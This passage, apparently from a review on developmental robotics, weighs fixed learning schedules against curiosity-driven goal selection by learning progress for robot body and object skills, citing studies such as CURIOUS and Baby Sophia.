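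Staging may be unnecessary, because robots that choose what to practise by their progress can learn easy skills before hard ones without a schedule. In five runs that Colas and colleagues show, the arm always learned to position its gripper first and to push a cube second, while the order of the two harder skills varied. Blaes and colleagues' agent learned to move itself before it learned to use the tool. But these results don't prove that choosing by progress produced the order, since, as Colas and colleagues point out, an agent that practises at random will also learn easy skills first.

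A fixed schedule requires the designer to know how long the robot will take to learn about its body. In the four-option example, five presses leave a third of the forearm's prediction error, while fifty remove almost all of it, but most of those presses add little. The schedule would also need to reopen the first stage whenever the body changed. A robot that keeps some body goals available can return to them on its own, as the arm did when its perception of the cube shifted.

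Staging therefore seems most useful when the later reward excludes the body. If the robot chooses among goals for both its body and objects, its learning progress can mostly determine when it practices each one. None of these studies compared the two approaches directly, and their body goals were simple, usually a position given by two or three numbers.

A body with skin would offer many more goals, and how the designer groups them could matter as much as the schedule. If all the skin formed one module alongside four for objects, the random part of the CURIOUS formula would give skin at least 8% of ordinary attempts. If each of the 34 body parts used to test Baby Sophia had its own module, skin would get at least 36% in total, even after the robot had mastered every part.
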